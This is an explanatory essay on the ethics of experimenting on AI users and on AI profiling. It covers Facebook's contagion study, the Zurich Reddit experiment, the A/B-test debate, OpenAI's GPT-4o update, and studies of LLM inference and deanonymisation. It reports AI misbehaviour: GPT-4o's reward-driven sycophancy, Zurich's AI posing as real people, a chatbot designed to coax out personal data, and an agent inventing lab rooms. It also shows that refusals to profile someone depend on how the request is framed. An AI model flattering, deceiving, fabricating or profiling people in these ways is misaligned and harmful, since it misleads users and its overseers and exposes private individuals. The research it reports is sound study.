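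Facebook did not tell users about the experiment. The researchers wrote that users had given informed consent by accepting the company's data policy, but the journalist Kashmir Hill found that the policy did not mention research until four months after the experiment. Even with that mention, users would not have learned from the policy what the study involved or how to refuse.

The Common Rule did not apply to Facebook, which had run the experiment itself as a private company. It might have applied through Cornell University, where Jeffrey Hancock worked, but Cornell treated the data as already collected. Its ethics board decided that no review was necessary because Hancock had seen only the results and not the users' data, according to a statement quoted in *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review*. The editor who handled the paper told Retraction Watch that she had understood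 the data to be a "pre-existing dataset".

After a public outcry, the journal published an expression of concern that participants had not given consent or been able to opt out, but it did not retract the paper. Two law professors wrote to the journal, the federal office for research protections and the Federal Trade Commission, asking for better rules. One of them reported in The Laboratorium's *Three Letters About the Facebook Study* (2014) that Cornell, in its latest agreement with the government, had promised to apply the Common Rule only to federally funded research. Facebook set up an internal review process later that year.

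Ethics review might not have prevented Facebook's emotional contagion experiment. According to the Center for Health Journalism's *Controversy simmers over Facebook’s 'emotional contagion' study*, a review board would have decided whether consent was necessary and could have waived it. But the board could also have required Facebook to tell users afterwards, or asked how the experiment would affect people who were already depressed.

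### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

The Zurich researchers did go to an ethics committee. They wanted to know whether AI could change people's minds in ordinary online debate, and chose Change My View, a Reddit forum with almost four million members. People post an opinion for others to argue against and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their view.

From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers used AI to write more than 1,700 comments, which they posted from accounts that appeared to belong to ordinary people. In some comments the AI posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. One version of the system saw only the post it was answering. Another also received a second model's guesses at the writer's age, gender, ethnicity, location and political views, based on their posting history. A third imitated comments that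 had earned deltas before. The researchers checked each comment before posting it. They falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent.

The comments earned 137 deltas. In a draft of their results, the researchers reported success rates of 18% for the version with profiles, 17% for the version without them and 9% for the imitator, compared with about 3% for human commenters. The comparison with humans is rough because they did not assign human commenters to posts at random. The researchers had assembled sensitive personal data on people for profiles that made almost no difference, and the small gain could easily be chance.

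No American rule applied, because a Swiss university ran the study without US federal support. The Swiss law on human research did not apply either, because it covers research on diseases and how the body works. The faculty's ethics committee reviewed the project in 2024 and called it exceptionally challenging. It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as fully as possible and follow the platform's rules, but this advice was not binding. The forum required people to disclose AI-written comments, and the researchers deliberately broke that rule, arguing that disclosure would have ruined the experiment.

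The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025. The moderators told the forum in April and complained to the university. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended publication, arguing that the findings were important and the risks minimal. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief lawyer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and threatened legal action. The researchers then decided not to publish, and the university said its committee would review such studies more strictly.

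The forum's moderators and Reddit's lawyers did more to protect the users than research ethics did, but only after the experiment was over. Facebook's experiment had no outside review that could have stopped it. Reviewers of the Zurich experiment identified the main problems in advance but had no power to make the researchers fix them.

### What the view asks for

The mildest demand is that companies tell users about a test. An assistant could tell the teacher that she is in a trial of reply styles and what the company is measuring, and let her leave the trial while keeping the service. Some tests would fail if people knew the details. The Belmont Report lets researchers withhold some information if they truly need to, if the undisclosed risks are no more than minimal, and if they plan to inform people afterwards where appropriate. They may not hide a risk to secure cooperation, or withhold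 information merely because disclosing it would be inconvenient.

Few people who hold this view would require consent for every minor change, such as a new button colour. A reasonable threshold is the Common Rule's standard of minimal risk, which means no more harm or discomfort than people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine examinations. Comparing two typefaces is below that threshold, but testing whether an AI companion can make lonely teenagers more attached to it is probably above it, and should require consent from the teenagers and their parents. The EU's AI Act already requires consent for some real-world tests of high-risk systems.

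Review before release would require a committee that has at least one member from outside the company and the authority to block a release. The committee would have to consider the long-range effects that the Common Rule excludes from boards' review, because Taylor worries most about these effects.

A stopping rule would commit the company in advance to ending a test that appears to do harm. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company compares two versions of an assistant on 100,000 people each, and about 50 people in each group would normally write about harming themselves during the test. The company could agree to stop if the new version's group had 30 more such people than the other. If the new version were harmless, a gap that large would occur by chance in about one test in 700. The company would need a higher threshold if it checked every day, because each check is another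 opportunity for a gap to appear by chance.

Computer scientists already have similar guidance in the Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012. It adapts the Belmont principles to research on computers and networks and adds a fourth, respect for law and public interest. Under the report, researchers should identify everyone a study might affect and respect people who are affected without being its targets. This would include the teacher's sister, whom a consent form for users leaves out. Researchers should also plan how to limit any harm that occurs. The report is not binding, and it was written mainly with network security research in mind.

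Ethics boards have so far focused much more on researchers who use AI than on companies that release it. Rutgers (2025) lists two resources by Tamiko Eto, who advises ethics boards on AI, among the references for its guidance on consent in AI studies: an October 2025 guide to wording consent forms and a decision tree for choosing the level of review. Vox interviewed Eto for *Will AI make research on humans… less human?* (2025), which warns that protections for human subjects have not kept up with AI and that people's data may be used in ways they don't know about.

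Federal officials have mostly asked questions. *The Evolving Landscape of Human Research with AI* (2024) records a workshop on the risks AI poses in research and how they might inform policy, held by the Office for Human Research Protections, the part of HHS that oversees the Common Rule. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test their companion chatbots for harm before and after release. An ethics board would have asked much the same thing before millions of people started using the chatbots.

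## The view that product testing should not be treated as research

A company can, without asking anyone, change how its assistant answers everyone who can't sleep. But if it first tries the new reply on a random half of them, many critics would want an ethics board to approve the test. Michelle Meyer, a bioethicist and legal scholar, thinks this demand is misplaced. In *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation* (2015), she uses the term "A/B illusion" for the mistake of finding a randomised comparison more suspicious than giving everyone one of the same options untested.

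Meyer and the psychologist Christopher Chabris describe a chief executive who suspects that her employees would save more for retirement if a letter told them what colleagues their age save. She is free to send the letter to everyone or to no one. To find out whether it works, she has to send it to a random half of them without telling anyone beforehand, because employees who knew about the comparison might behave differently. Each employee then either gets the letter or doesn't, and the company could have chosen either option for the whole staff on a whim.

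An invented example shows how little users can lose from a comparison. Suppose that one of two replies about insomnia helps 50% of people and the other helps 40%, but nobody knows which is which. If the company guesses, it can expect to help 45% of people this month and every month afterwards. If it splits users at random for a month, it also helps 45% that month, and with enough users it can then identify the better reply and help 50% from then on. Even if its designers guess right 70% of the time, following their guess helps only 47% on average. Compared with that, the trial helps 2 percentage points fewer people in the first month and 3 points more in the next.

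Research rules can discourage a company from comparing two options while leaving it free to guess which is better. According to Meyer (2015), in *New York Times Op-Ed on the A/B Illusion*, some university ethics boards have insisted that companies tell employees about such a test afterwards. Managers who feared outrage refused, so the test did not go ahead. Tom Beauchamp, who drafted the Belmont Report, has argued that its line between research and practice protects research subjects too much and patients too little.

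Meyer's argument covers only low-risk tests of a company's own practices, where the people tested stand to benefit from the result and asking them first would spoil it. It isn't enough that asking would be inconvenient. She also favours outside review beforehand and an explanation afterwards, and she and several colleagues wrote that the researchers behind Facebook's emotional contagion experiment should have done both. But she thinks Facebook had good reason to investigate, since earlier studies had reached opposite conclusions about whether its news feed made people unhappy.

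### Do people object to experiments as such?

In one of Meyer's examples, the education company Pearson randomly assigned schools to use its software with or without encouraging messages. The test drew public criticism, though apparently nobody had objected to the earlier software, which had no such messages. Students who got no messages attempted more problems.

Meyer, Heck and colleagues ran 16 studies with 5,873 participants to find out whether this reaction is common, and reported them in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (2019). Each participant read about one decision and rated how appropriate it was from 1 to 5. In the first study, a hospital director wanted to prevent deadly infections by reminding doctors of the safety precautions. Printing the precautions on every doctor's badge scored 3.93 on average, and hanging posters of them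 in every treatment room scored 4.35. An experiment that randomly assigned patients to one or the other scored 2.74, which is 0.94 standard deviations below the badge and 1.32 below the poster. Both differences are large by psychology's usual standards.

The effect was smaller outside medicine, averaging 0.44 standard deviations in six areas such as self-driving cars and retirement plans, and it did not appear for basic income. Healthcare staff reacted much as the public did. When participants explained their ratings, 18% of those who had read about an experiment complained that nobody had asked for consent or given notice. Fewer than 1% of those who had read about a policy applied to everyone made the same complaint, although the description of the policy did not mention consent either.

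Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, objected that such ratings can arise even if nobody dislikes experiments. Suppose 30% of diners can't eat dairy and another 30% can't eat peanuts. A dessert with dairy is unacceptable to 30%, as is one with peanuts, but an experiment that assigns the two desserts at random is unacceptable to 60%. The fair comparison is between the experiment and the option each person likes least. Since each of Meyer's participants had rated only one option, Dietvorst and colleagues estimated the least-liked ratings by statistical pairing. In seven of the nine areas, the average rating was 3.44 for the worse option and 3.48 for the experiment, so the aversion disappeared.

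They thought the two remaining scenarios, including the hospital one, had a different flaw. A reader learns only from the description of the experiment that the director has two ways to save lives and is withholding one from each patient. In an earlier paper, *Critical condition*, the same researchers (Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn, 2020) had found that people accepted corporate experiments whenever they accepted every policy being tested, even if the experiment involved deception. If they rejected one of the policies, they also rejected the experiment, but less strongly than the policy itself.

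Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, then asked 1,955 people to rate both policies and the experiment. In four of five scenarios, all but the one about self-driving cars, people rated the experiment lower on average than their own least-liked policy, so the dessert problem can't be the whole explanation. Opinion was also divided, with 44% ranking the experiment last and 37% ranking it first.

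In later studies, aversion to experiments depended heavily on the question. Vogt, Heck and colleagues, in *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials*, surveyed 2,149 clinicians and 2,909 laypeople during the COVID-19 pandemic. Depending on the scenario, between 28% and 57% rated the experiment below both treatments, but average aversion was close to zero for trials of new COVID-19 drugs and vaccines, where nobody could assume that doctors already knew the answer. Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb* reports that Mazar, Elbæk and Mitkidis ran seven studies and found aversion only in the one that copied the original exactly. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, replied that the other six changed too many things at once to show which change mattered.

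People may also disapprove of an experiment and still choose it. *Revealed preferences for policy experiments* (Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse, 2025) reports a survey of Germans about two ways of getting poor households to replace old refrigerators. Of those asked which option was most moral, 39% picked a randomised test, but 61% of those asked what should happen, or what they would do, picked it. In a separate group, whose choice could actually decide how the programme treated 200 households, 72% chose the test. So did 67% of a small group of policy-makers and practitioners.

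None of this research can settle whether a company should need permission, because the number of people who object does not determine whether the objection is right. But the two camps give companies similar advice. *Why do people hate corporate experiments?*, an article from the Spanish business school Esade, concludes from Mislavsky's work that a company should test only policies that people would accept outside an experiment. Meyer's argument depends on the same condition.

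### Where the argument holds

Many tests easily meet this condition. Suppose an assistant explains a chemical reaction with either a diagram or a worked problem. The chemistry teacher would be content with either, so choosing one at random would not give her anything she could reasonably refuse.

This condition is much harder to meet when one version is meant to change people's mood, beliefs or attachment. Meyer gives the example of Facebook adjusting its news feed to tilt an election. Facebook should not do this to anyone, so there is no acceptable policy to test. The same seems true of a companion app that tries out farewells to see which one keeps lonely users talking longest. In the insomnia example, the trial was worthwhile because success meant helping people sleep. If success means more minutes in the app, users may be worse off in the months after the trial than during it. The law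 professor Ryan Calo raised a similar objection to Meyer's article with Chabris, that "sometimes firms are experimenting to extract rent", meaning to get more money out of their customers. Meyer answered that her argument does not cover such tests.

In slides for a talk on her experiments, Meyer (2019) wrote that organisations with captive audiences, such as hospitals and schools, often have an ethical obligation to experiment. Their patients and pupils will be subject to some policy in any case, and it is better to know what it does. This is a good reason for a school to compare two AI tutors before it makes one compulsory. It is a weaker reason to let the tutor's maker run tests unsupervised, since pupils who must use the product can't protect themselves by quitting. The company also can't rely on a drop in use to warn it of a problem, because pupils will keep logging in however much they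 dislike the new version.

The difference between kinds of test is clearer when the subjects are children. *Terracotta*, an article about software for classroom experiments, points out that a teacher who tries something new on a whole class exposes pupils to the same risk of worse teaching as a controlled trial would, and learns less. That is a fair defence of comparing two ways to teach fractions, but not of comparing how attached 13-year-olds become to two versions of an AI companion, because parents who would accept either lesson might well refuse both companions.

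### The GPT-4o update

Meyer's argument also assumes that the comparison will show which version is better for people, but one of OpenAI's comparisons in April 2025 did not. The company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later because it was sycophantic. The update flattered users, and it also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

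According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company tested the new model before the release by giving it to a small number of users and looking at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two replies they preferred side by side, and how they used the product. These users seemed to like it. The company's automated evaluations also looked good, but none of the evaluations it required before a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the user data and evaluation results instead.

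The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault, because people often like being flattered. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training reward signals. OpenAI thinks this probably contributed to the problem by weakening another signal that had kept sycophancy in check. So training encouraged the model to win approval, which the test then counted as success. A much larger test with the same measures would probably have produced the same wrong result with greater statistical confidence.

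The test also did not show how the model affected people over time. In a statement quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on the company's community forum, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. If the teacher asks whether to stop speaking to her sister and the assistant praises her courage, she may give the reply a thumbs up that evening and regret the advice a month later.

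A defender of product testing can reply that OpenAI would have released the update even without an A/B test, and that the remedy is a better test. Both points are reasonable arguments for testing, but they don't justify letting the company alone choose what to measure. An outside reviewer might have asked how the test would detect harm to someone who was enjoying the conversation.

### The OpenAI and MIT study

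OpenAI already had an example of such a test. In March 2025, its researchers and the MIT Media Lab's had published a four-week randomised study of 981 people who used ChatGPT. The participants had agreed to take part, and an ethics board had approved the study. The researchers divided them into nine groups, combining three ways of using the chatbot (typing, speaking to a neutral voice or speaking to a more engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, impersonal or on any topic they liked). Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

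The voice versions at first seemed to leave people less lonely and less dependent than typing did, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. People assigned personal topics became slightly lonelier than those who talked about whatever they liked, but tended to depend on the chatbot less. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier and more dependent, and spent less time with others. The researchers didn't assign the amount of use, so lonely people may simply have used it more. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT made people lonelier than they would otherwise have been.

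Even so, a company can evidently ask for consent, submit to review and still learn something about attachment. Participants who know that researchers are interested in loneliness may answer differently, so such studies can't replace every unannounced test. But this one did measure outcomes that thumbs-up ratings miss. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI acknowledged that its research on emotional reliance had not yet become part of its pre-release checks.

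### Proposals between the two views

Calo has proposed that companies set up "consumer subject review boards", ethics boards for experiments on customers. Meyer supports such review but doubts that companies should copy university boards. University boards can block valuable studies, and they almost never check whether researchers follow their submitted plans. She would keep their requirement for members from outside the institution and outside science, since employees share an interest in the product and a way of looking at it. A company could let outsiders see its plans and still protect its trade secrets.

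A code of conduct for A/B tests would be cheaper. It could start with Esade's rule and its suggestion that a company survey people first if it is unsure whether they would accept a policy. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* recommends getting consent, or explaining the test afterwards, when a test covers a sensitive topic or uses tactics that people might consider manipulative. Meyer adds that when a company tests without consent, learns something important and decides not to act on it, it should in some cases at least publish the result so that users can decide what to do. She praises Riot Games, maker of the online game League of Legends, for being open about its experiments on reducing harassment among players.

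Other proposals reserve formal review for riskier products. Meyer suggests that some products should be tested on small groups before release, as new drugs are, when serious harm is likely enough to justify the delay. Such trials can miss harms that are subtle or slow to appear, and most organisations could not function if they tested every change this way. But digital tests tend to be quick and cheap, so she thinks software companies have less excuse than others for skipping them.

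Deciding which changes are risky is difficult. OpenAI expected the GPT-4o update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance, so a rule that relied on the company's own estimate of the risk would probably not have required a review. The rule could instead depend on how people use a product. OpenAI said it had not fully recognised how many people now ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Such use could be enough on its own to require review of any change to the model's personality.

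After the update, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and bad personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models first, which would bring part of its testing closer to informed consent. There is little public evidence on whether such procedures, or company review boards in general, prevent harm. Meyer suggested running randomised experiments to find out, comparing several kinds of board and several sets of rules with each other and with having none, though she did not expect any company to do it.

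## How much present AI systems can find out about a person

People who post online or write to an assistant often don't know how much they are revealing, because a language model can work out facts they never stated. This complicates asking for their consent.

### Guessing facts from ordinary text

*Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeats an example from earlier research. A blogger writes about always getting stuck at one intersection waiting for a hook turn, about a shop that now charges more for "34d", and about watching Twin Peaks after school. The blogger doesn't mention a city, sex or age, but hook turns are a peculiarity of Melbourne's traffic, 34D is a bra size, and Twin Peaks first ran in the early 1990s. A model that has learned these facts can infer that the blogger is probably a woman aged 45 to 50 in Melbourne.

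Robin Staab and colleagues showed in 2023 that language models could guess personal details about real Reddit users. Khan, He and colleagues repeated the method with GPT-4o in *GraphProfiler* (2026). On invented users, the model was right 88.7% of the time across eight kinds of fact, including income, occupation and place of birth. On 208 real Reddit users, it was right about age and sex 92.1% of the time, even though the researchers had filtered out comments that stated either directly. The marking was fairly lenient, since an age range counted as correct if it contained the true age.

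Khan and colleagues also built a tool that records which posts led to each guess. It was somewhat less accurate, but it traced a typical guess about a Reddit user to around 3% of that person's posts. GPT-4o guessed correctly 51.9% of the time from those posts alone, compared with 7.5% from the same number of random posts. People might therefore reduce the risk by rewriting a few posts, if they knew which ones and had not left the same clues elsewhere.

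Conversations with an assistant also reveal personal information. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 consenting people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They used software to remove messages in which people stated details such as their age, gender or religion. Llama 3.3, a model that anyone can download, then predicted each person's country, gender and age bracket from the remaining messages. On a measure that penalises both missed and false predictions, where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. The first 5% of a history contained most of the information the model could extract about country and gender.

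The model's mistakes followed stereotypes. It tended to associate technical topics with men and fluent English with Americans. It classified half of the women as men, placed about half of the Pakistanis in the wrong country, and got the age of everyone over 45 wrong. It might well have classified the chemistry teacher, whose chats are full of reaction equations, as a young man. That would hide her real age and sex, but anyone who relied on the guess would treat her as a young man.

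People seem to be worse than models at inferring personal facts. In *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025), 20 graduate students in computer science tried to work out 12 facts about invented people from posts with pictures. They were right 36% of the time on average. Every model in the comparison was more accurate and much faster.

### Putting a name to an account

Re-identification means finding out who stands behind an anonymous or pseudonymous record. To measure it, researchers need people who look anonymous but whose names they know. For *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues found 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages. They removed names, links and account handles, then gave an AI agent a description of each person based on their posts. The agent searched the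 web, named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and abstained on the other 87.

Precision is the share of the agent's answers that were right, here 226 of 251, or 90%. Recall is the share of all targets that the agent named correctly, here 226 of 338, or 67%. An attacker who accepts only the model's most confident answers usually gets higher precision but lower recall. High recall is the greatest danger to someone with a secret account, while low precision endangers strangers, because the agent will name some of them by mistake.

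Each search cost between $1 and $4. Lermen and colleagues do not think the agent noticed anything a skilled investigator would have missed, but an investigator might have needed hours for each person.

They also tested a cheaper method for large numbers of accounts. A model summarises what each account reveals, software picks out the most similar profiles, and a stronger model compares them and decides whether any match is good enough. They used it to look for the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. When 99% of the matches had to be correct, this method found 45% of the owners, while an older statistical method found 0.1%.

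Being one of many candidates protected people less than one might expect. At 90% precision, recall fell only from 68% among 1,000 candidates to 55% among 89,000. Writing less made a bigger difference. When Lermen and colleagues tried to link people's comments in one Reddit film forum to their comments in others, they matched 3% of those who had mentioned just one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. Platforms could also make such searches harder by limiting bulk downloads of their users' posts.

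### Why removing names is no longer enough

Facts that are harmless separately can together identify one person. Suppose a country has 50 million adults and one in 5,000 teaches chemistry, which leaves 10,000 people. If one in 20 of those works at a village school, 500 remain. If one in 20 of the 500 sings in a choir, 25 remain, and if one in 25 of those grew up abroad, about one remains. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the facts are unrelated. Software that masks names would leave all four facts in the text.

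In 2000 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated that 87% of Americans could be uniquely identified by their postcode, date of birth and sex. But linking records used to require either structured data and a purpose-built method, or a lot of patient work. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, tested whether general-purpose agents can now link records without them.

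Researchers took 1,000 users from a set of film ratings that Netflix had released without names. They gave an agent a few of one user's ratings, with some scores and dates slightly changed, and asked it to find that user. With two ratings, GPT-5 succeeded 79% of the time and Claude 4.5 53%, compared with 56% for a well-known statistical method designed for the task. With eight ratings, all three were right at least 97% of the time.

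In a less tidy test, Ko and colleagues gave an agent 40 search histories that the internet company AOL had released in 2006. They had picked histories that kept returning to the same places, jobs or interests. Using public sources, the researchers could confirm the names the agent gave for ten of the users.

Their benchmark of weak cues uses pairs of invented tables, one anonymised, with ten records each and exactly one person in common. When the researchers asked only for an ordinary analysis, such as whether customers who write reviews also spend more, Claude 4.5 still matched that person in 77% of cases on average, and GPT-5 in 13%. When they asked for anyone who appeared in both tables, the figures rose to 92% and 85%. Real tables are usually much larger and may contain people with almost identical records, so matching should be harder.

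*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested how much heavier editing of a text helps to prevent identification. Wen and Li had a model write 822 interviews, without people's names, based on real people who had introduced themselves publicly on Reddit. They tested 15 model set-ups, 11 of them with web search. The five best all used web search, and each identified 47% to 48% of the interviewees. Wen and Li then edited, in various ways, 143 interviews whose interviewees at least one set-up had identified.

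| What the researchers did to the text | Interviewees identified, average of 12 set-ups |
|---|---|
| No further editing | 75.1% |
| Masked the remaining names of places, organisations and so on | 62.0% |
| Masked these names and paraphrased the rest | 45.9% |
| Removed passages that a specially trained model had marked as identifying | 35.1% |
| Replaced true details with plausible false ones | 34.2% |

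Masking names is the standard method, but at least one set-up still identified the interviewee in 85% of the masked interviews. False details gave the best protection of these edits, but they made the interviews partly untrue. Some models detected the contradictions, attributed them to transcription errors and still named the right person. Removing pages from the web would not be a complete defence either, because three models without web search identified between 15% and 28% of all 822 interviewees from what they had learned in training.

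Some services offer anonymity by passing people's prompts on to an AI company without names or internet addresses. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) tested whether the company could still identify people by comparing these prompts with older conversations from known customers. They could link at least one anonymous conversation to the right person for 50% to 75% of about 30 coding agent users, but for at most about 10% of several hundred or more users of a general chatbot. At this setting, they also wrongly matched 10% of people who had never been customers. The coding agent users had nearly four times as many conversations each, which probably made them easier to recognise. Rewriting the prompts in a uniform style made little difference, but linking people was harder when the company's older conversations were out of date.

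### Building a profile from a name

An agent can also start with a name and collect information about that person. Chen and colleagues built such an agent, partly to show people how exposed they are. It searches the web, discards pages that seem to be about someone else, and uses what it has found to choose its next searches. It also draws conclusions from facts found in different places.

They first tried the agent on 30 computer scientists, giving it only each person's name and affiliation. Using Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent found about 96 facts per person, 93% of them correct. This took 21 minutes and cost less than $3. Human experts took 18 minutes and found 15 facts, all of them correct. Using GPT-4o, the agent found 70 facts in about five minutes, with similar accuracy.

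Chen and colleagues then recruited 30 volunteers of different ages and occupations to check what the agent found about them. The agent, now using GPT-4.1, found about 68 facts per person in six minutes, and the volunteers confirmed 92% of them. An average profile therefore still had about five errors, and a stranger who bought it could not easily tell which facts were wrong.

One volunteer had posted about cafés and restaurants in two cities. No single post was sensitive, but the agent worked out the volunteer's weekly commute, the location of the family home and approximate income from the places, times and prices. The volunteer confirmed all of this and was deeply shocked.

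People have only limited control over such a profile. Three quarters of the volunteers discovered information that others had published about them without their consent, which they could not have removed by editing their own pages. Adding text to a personal page to confuse the agent had almost no effect. Asking the publishers to remove the information worked better. Chen and colleagues helped volunteers do this using the agent's reports, and the publishers took down the original pages and later copies.

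### Drawing people out in conversation

A chatbot can also ask people for personal information. Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, randomly assigned 502 people to talk to one of 12 chatbots, each combining one of three models with one of four conversation styles. Some chatbots behaved normally, some openly asked for personal details, some gave a useful answer before asking, and some offered sympathy, told short stories about other people and promised confidentiality.

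The chatbots designed to extract information got significantly more of it than the ordinary ones. Sympathy worked best, although the researchers had expected useful answers to. People who talked to the sympathetic chatbots also saw little more risk to their privacy than those who talked to the ordinary ones. Warning people about chatbots designed to extract information may therefore do little good, since people would first have to notice that they were talking to one.

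An assistant that is sympathetic only because it was trained to be might lead people to reveal information in much the same way. The experiment did not test this, because the researchers had told the sympathetic chatbots to collect information.

AI interviewers ask people questions openly and on a large scale. Park and colleagues used one to interview the 1,052 Americans they simulated. In December 2025 Anthropic introduced Anthropic Interviewer and published its conversations with 1,250 professionals about how they use AI at work. A model can hold all of these interviews at once, while a human researcher would need months. Unlike a questionnaire, it can also follow up on an interesting answer.

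The follow-up questions made some participants identifiable. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) examined the 125 interviews with scientists, from which Anthropic had removed some identifying details. In 24 of them, the scientist mentioned published work. An agent with web search linked six of these to specific publications, for less than 50 cents and in about four minutes each. Some of the publications were single-author theses, which identified the participant. Several participants had revealed the decisive details gradually, as the interviewer asked for more.

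Being identified could harm these participants. Some had admitted to doubts about their technical skills or criticised their colleagues, and some may have described uses of AI that their employers forbid. When Li reported the problem, Anthropic replied that participants had consented to the public release of their transcripts and that removing details was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But the interviewer had told participants from the general workforce that their answers "won't be personally attributed to you", which many people would take as a promise of anonymity.

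Other researchers have had similar results with the same interviews. Ko and colleagues also confirmed the identities of six scientists. Lermen and colleagues tried to identify 33 and believe they got nine right. Wen and Li ran a search on all 1,250 interviews and kept only the 43 cases (3.4%) in which repeated runs agreed on the same person. Nobody outside Anthropic can check these matches against a list of participants.

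### Browsers, mailboxes, cameras and wearables

An assistant with access to someone's accounts and devices has less need to guess about that person, since it can look up a receipt or a medical appointment in their email.

Browser assistants are add-ons that let people ask an AI model about the page they are looking at. *Big Help or Big Brother?* (2025) audited Google Chrome assistants that work on any website, because these can have continuing access to everything a user browses. One of them, Merlin, had a million users. Merlin works through its developer's servers, so whatever it uses from a page has to leave the user's computer. If someone asks for a summary with a bank statement open, the statement could be sent to those servers.

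Zaman and Garimella measured what browsing data adds to what chats reveal about a person. Of their participants, 212 Indians also donated their Google searches and YouTube histories. Searches revealed more about religion and income, while ChatGPT conversations revealed more about age, education and voting preference. An assistant built into a browser could have access to both.

Photographs may reveal more than the photographer intends. *Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) describes a craze in April 2025 for uploading pictures of dimly lit bars and street corners to ChatGPT, which quickly and often correctly identified the locations. This was not a controlled test, and people were probably more likely to share the successes. Some image files also contain hidden data about where and how they were made. Of 49 images that Chen and colleagues' agent collected, seven still had such data, in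 some cases including the location. Websites can remove this data automatically when someone uploads a picture, but the visible scene can still reveal the location.

Wearables can record things nobody would think to type, such as pulse or hand movements. Those with a camera or microphone also record whoever is nearby. The wearer can take the device off or refuse to connect it to an assistant, but if a teacher wore one in class, her pupils would have no such control.

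### What the tests leave open

Most of the re-identification tests probably overstate the danger to someone who is trying hard to hide. Lermen and colleagues could check their agent's answers only because its targets had published their real names, and they say that such profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. Even with the names removed afterwards, the profiles were written by people who weren't trying to hide. A whistleblower would presumably avoid mentioning her employer and might change a few details.

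Wen and Li's invented interviews have a similar weakness. The model that wrote them was told to include as many facts about the person as it naturally could, and about half of the known facts came up within eight answers. This may partly explain why the best models identified nearly half of these interviewees, while Wen and Li found matches for only 3.4% of Anthropic's real ones. Wen and Li also used a weaker model and a stricter test for the real interviews.

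The risk varies a lot with the person. In the invented interviews, models correctly and confidently named 51% of professors on average, but only 6% of actors. A professor's publications and employer are easy to look up and seldom fit anyone else, whereas many actors share the same film credits. The chemistry teacher has published much less than a professor, so an agent would probably find her harder to identify, unless her school's website has a lot of information about her.

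False matches are likely to be a bigger problem in practice than in the tests. In most of Lermen and colleagues' experiments, every person they looked for was among the candidates. They estimate that if only one account in 10,000 had a match, their method could still find 9% of the identifiable people at 90% precision. Among a million such accounts, 100 would have a match, and the method would have to find nine of them while giving only one wrong name. The researchers tested it on just 5,000 accounts without a match, far too few to show that it makes only one such mistake in a million. A wrong name can do serious harm if, for example, an employer is looking for the author of an anonymous complaint.

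Refusals make the results harder to interpret. The agent refused or abstained for 22 of the 33 scientists whom Lermen and colleagues tried to identify. Counting refusals as failures measures a model's willingness rather than its ability. Willingness also depends on how the request reaches the model. Google's ready-made research agent refused every time Chen and colleagues asked it to profile someone, but the same underlying model refused only 3% of the time inside their own agent. Each step in profiling someone looks like ordinary searching or summarising, so a model may have little reason to refuse it.

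The results also go out of date quickly. GPT-4.1 Mini, a small model from April 2025, identified 42% of the interviewees in Wen and Li's 143 interviews, and GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, identified 95%. Two of Wen and Li's five best set-ups used models that anyone can download and run, so no company could monitor how people use them or cut off someone who misuses them.

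## Whether AI systems collect data or experiment on people unasked

An AI system that can profile a stranger for a few dollars may never do so unless someone asks. This is hard to test because somebody has nearly always given the system a task, and collecting the data may just be part of that task. Testing it requires comparing what the system did with what people told it to do. In some well-documented cases, systems have misled or investigated people without any known instruction to do so, but none of these cases clearly shows a system studying people for a purpose that nobody had given it.

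### Agents told to run an experiment

The organisation AI Digest runs AI Village, a project that gives several AI agents a computer each, internet access and a shared group chat. The organisers assign the agents an open-ended goal. In 2025 one goal was to design, run and write up an experiment on people within two weeks, so the idea of experimenting came from the organisers.

AI Village's *Research Robots* describes how agents running on models such as GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose to study how much people trust recommendations from an AI. They planned 18 experimental conditions and 126 participants, or seven per condition. Claude Sonnet 3.7 added laboratory rooms and time slots that did not exist.

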